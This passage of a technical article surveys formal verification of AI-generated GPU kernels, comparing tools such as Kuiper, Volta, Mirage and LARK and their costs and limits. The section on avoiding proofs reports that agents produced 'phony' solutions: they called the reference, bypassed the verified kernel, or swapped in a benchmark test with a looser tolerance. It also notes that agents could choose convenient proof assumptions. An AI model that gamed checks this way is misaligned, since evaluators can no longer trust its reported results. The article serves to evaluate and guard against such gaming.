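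- **Permissions.** Each thread may read A and B, and it alone owns one entry of C. Two threads can't own the same entry, so they can't both write to it.
- **A result for each thread.** When the thread finishes, its entry equals the sum of products for that row and column.
- **A loop invariant.** After l steps, the running total equals the sum of the first l products. The checker verifies that this is true at the start and that each step keeps it true, so it holds at the end of a loop of any length.
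- **A result for the whole kernel.** The threads together cover every entry, so C equals A × B.

The last item catches kernels that start too few threads. The plain CUDA version in the same paper divides the number of entries by 1,024 and rounds down, so it is correct only if the number of entries is a multiple of 1,024. In Kuiper, the programmer has to state this condition or fix the code.

The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and worked in two phases. In the first, they wrote a kernel and ran KernelBench's test on it, and they could use `admit()` to make the checker accept a step without proof. In the second, they removed the `admit()` calls and wrote the specification and the proof, guided by error messages that identify the exact step still unproved.

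The result was a verified kernel for each of KernelBench's 100 Level 1 tasks, and all of them also pass the benchmark's own test. A human author planned the work, reviewed every kernel and helped when agents got stuck, so this is not a success rate for models working alone. The paper also doesn't separate the two models' results. A few technical proofs about which parts of the GPU can access which data are still missing. Once the agents had proved a kernel for mean squared error, reusing that work greatly reduced the effort for three other loss functions, which took about 60 lines each.

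Martínez and Sorensen give no speedups and say the kernels are not yet competitive with hand-tuned CUDA. The proofs don't slow a kernel down, because the translator leaves them out of the CUDA code. Kuiper's developers have written other verified matrix multiplications, some of which are competitive with NVIDIA's library.

*ProofWright* (2025) uses agents to add annotations to existing CUDA code so that a verifier can check it. According to Martínez and Sorensen, ProofWright proved memory safety and the absence of conflicts between threads for 74 percent of Level 1 kernels, but equivalence to the PyTorch program for only 14 percent.

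### Comparing formulas instead of outputs

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) describes Volta, a tool that runs two kernels on symbols instead of numbers and compares the resulting formulas. It needs neither a special language nor an AI agent.

Suppose the task is to add four numbers, a, b, c and d. The reference adds them from left to right. The new kernel splits the sum between two threads, and Volta would check it like this:

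1. It runs thread 0 up to the barrier. The thread stores a + c in shared memory, and Volta records which memory cells it used.
2. It runs thread 1 up to the barrier. This thread stores b + d.
3. If one thread has written to a cell that the other also used, with no barrier in between, Volta reports a conflict and stops.
4. After the barrier, thread 0 adds the two partial sums, which gives (a + c) + (b + d).
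5. Volta runs the reference the same way and gets ((a + b) + c) + d.
6. It subtracts one formula from the other. Everything cancels, so the kernels agree for all real numbers. If the new kernel had left out d, the difference would be d, and Volta would reject it.

Running the threads in one order is enough, because Driscoll and colleagues proved that if no conflict occurs, every other order leads to the same formulas. They also proved that a program can always decide whether two formulas of this kind are equal when they contain exponentials, as softmax does. Z3, a widely used general solver, could not verify their FlashAttention kernels, while Volta verified each of them in under three minutes.

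Volta also verified a convolution kernel that a language model had optimized over 13 rounds to run at 1.8 times PyTorch's speed. The verification took 46 seconds. Three matrix multiplication kernels written by Claude Code took less than a minute each to verify.

The tool works only if the tensor sizes are fixed and the code never branches on the data, which excludes sorting. It also doesn't support square roots, which many normalizations need. More seriously, the evaluation compared only the first group of threads in each kernel. In the Claude Code examples, this group computes one of 16,384 tiles of the output, so a kernel that computed only that tile would have passed. Checking every tile at 50 seconds each would take more than nine days on one processor core, though many cores could share the work.

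*Mirage* (2024), a system that searches for faster versions of tensor programs, uses random tests with a mathematical guarantee. It runs the original program and the faster version in finite fields, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime. Modulo 101, for instance, 70 + 50 is 19. This arithmetic involves no rounding, so the outputs have to match exactly. If a kernel fails to add a term d, its answer is right only when d is 0, and a random d has a 1 in 101 chance of being 0. Three independent tests would all miss the error about once in a million.

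The guarantee holds only for programs built from linear operations, division and limited use of exponentials. A kernel that checks for a special input value and then behaves differently is outside this class. *How well does graph superoptimization transfer?* (2026) adapts such a search to Huawei's Ascend chips. It relies mainly on formal rules instead of the random tests, which were too slow to run on the CPU.

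### Equal in exact arithmetic, different in floating point

The split sum shows what these methods leave out. Suppose the four numbers are 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 and 1, so the exact total is 2. Neighbouring FP32 numbers are 8 apart near 100,000,000.

The reference first adds 100,000,000 and 1, and the sum rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, and adding the last number gives 1. In the new kernel, thread 0 computes 0 and thread 1 computes 2, so the total is 2. The formulas are equal but the outputs differ, and here the new kernel's output is the accurate one.

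Volta, Mirage and LARK would all accept the split sum because they calculate with exact numbers. In Kuiper, a proof can guarantee the exact floating-point output for simple operations such as ReLU. Martínez and Sorensen count 14 such tasks, although their own list marks 22. For sums, matrix products and most other tasks, the proof shows only that the output approximates the right formula, with no limit on the error.

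One of the paper's matrix-vector kernels added about a million products in order and failed KernelBench's test because its output differed from PyTorch's by up to 53.5. Kahan compensation reduced the difference to about 0.03, but both versions satisfy the same specification. The paper calls the outputs "of order one", but if the inputs lie between 0 and 1, as in the benchmark's softmax task, the outputs are around 262,000. A difference of 53.5 is then an error of about 0.02 percent, roughly twice what the tolerance allows.

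Overflow is a bigger danger than rounding. Driscoll and colleagues use softmax as their main example and show that, for real numbers, the plain formula equals the version that first subtracts the largest input. In FP32, however, the plain formula overflows on large inputs. A proof in exact arithmetic therefore also needs a numerical test, and LARK's reports list the tolerance of that test next to the theorem.

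In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) avoid the gap by reasoning about FP32 numbers directly. This makes the order of addition part of the specification, so their method would reject the split sum even though its answer is more accurate. That is a serious limitation, since most fast kernels change the order. Functions such as the exponential have no exact model in Lean, so the proof treats them as unknown functions that both programs must call with the same arguments.

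The method catches errors that exact arithmetic hides. Claude Opus 5 wrote a ReLU that returned −0 for an input of −0, where the specification requires +0. That error rarely matters, but one in GPT-5.6 Terra's softmax could. It used a CUDA maximum function that ignores NaN, while the specification passes NaN on. The checker rejected all five of the model's attempts.

The researchers gave both models 30 KernelBench tasks that their tools could handle, with up to five valid attempts each. Lean checked that the result was right, and a second verifier, VerCors, checked memory safety and conflicts between threads:

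| Model | Right result proved | Safety proved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 23 | 11 |

A kernel can be safe even without a safety proof. In one matrix multiplication, every memory access was valid from the start, but VerCors couldn't confirm this until the model specified the array sizes.

### What a valid proof can still allow

If an agent can choose the conditions its proof assumes, it can prove a wrong kernel correct. For example, if it requires all inputs to be positive, a kernel that returns its input unchanged is a provably correct ReLU. Browne and colleagues tell their agent to assume as little as possible in its safety annotations, but nothing enforces this. LARK takes its conditions from the task before it receives the kernel, which is safer.

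The specification can also permit side effects that a user doesn't expect. For example, the specification of Kuiper's proved kernel for mean squared error explicitly allows it to overwrite the predictions it receives, which PyTorch's version leaves unchanged.

A proof wouldn't fix a bad task either. In KernelBench's Level 2 task 13, one kernel skipped the convolution and returned a constant. That kernel is correct, and one could prove it. A proof about the output also doesn't show how long the kernel takes, so the harness still needs its timing checks.

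Proofs also depend on definitions and tools that people have to trust. LARK's developers first defined one of the GPU's exponential instructions as e^x, then found by comparing their definitions with real hardware that it computes 2^x. An undetected error of this kind could have let a wrong kernel pass verification. LARK also models the GPU as having unlimited memory, so its proofs don't rule out writes beyond the end of an array. Browne and colleagues prove their results about a sequential translation of the CUDA code, and have to trust both the translator and an automatic solver.

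Agents can also avoid the proof. In the Kuiper project, they repeatedly produced what Martínez and Sorensen call "phony" solutions. Some called the PyTorch reference, some used handwritten CUDA that bypassed the verified kernel, and some replaced the benchmark's test with one that had a more convenient tolerance. The researchers wrote rules against these tricks, scanned the code for `admit()` and similar commands, and reviewed every solution by hand. An evaluator therefore has to confirm that the program being timed is the one that was proved correct.

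### Cost and coverage in late 2026

The most recent figures come from *LARK*, which tested proof-writing agents on kernels that had already been generated. GLM 5.3 proved 10 of 12 single operations correct in PTX, NVIDIA's low-level GPU language. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all five fused operations it tried, including FlashAttention. The agents also proved nine of ten kernels from widely used open-source software correct, and found the memory conflict in the tenth, llm.c's softmax. The researchers first had to adapt these open-source kernels, in most cases slightly changing their meaning, such as by treating 64-bit indices as 32-bit.

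Each proof by GLM 5.3 cost about $73 in model fees, including failed attempts. That is nearly five times the roughly $15 that Sakana AI spent to write and optimize a kernel in early 2025. Browne and colleagues' experiments with Claude Opus 5 took about nine hours, or 18 minutes per task, on one workstation without a GPU.

Proved kernels can be fast. On an H100, LARK's 17 PTX kernels had a geometric mean speedup of 5.5x over eager PyTorch and 2.6x over torch.compile. The 17 include two that no model managed to prove in PTX, but leaving them out barely changes the 5.5x figure. More importantly, all the kernels finish in 2 to 11 microseconds, so start-up time accounts for much of the comparison.

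LARK rejects code that uses atomic operations (which let many threads update one total), the asynchronous instructions of recent NVIDIA chips, or BF16 or 8-bit numbers. Many of the fastest kernels use at least one of these. NVIDIA's batched matrix multiplication, which relies on the asynchronous instructions, was 1.3 times as fast as the PTX kernel for the same task.

A failed proof is also only weak evidence of a bug. No model could prove the batched matrix multiplication kernel correct in PTX or CUDA, although the researchers found nothing wrong with it. A training system that rewarded only proved kernels would give no reward for such a kernel. For now, it makes more sense to use ordinary tests during the search, as the Kuiper agents did, and prove only the kernel someone intends to use.
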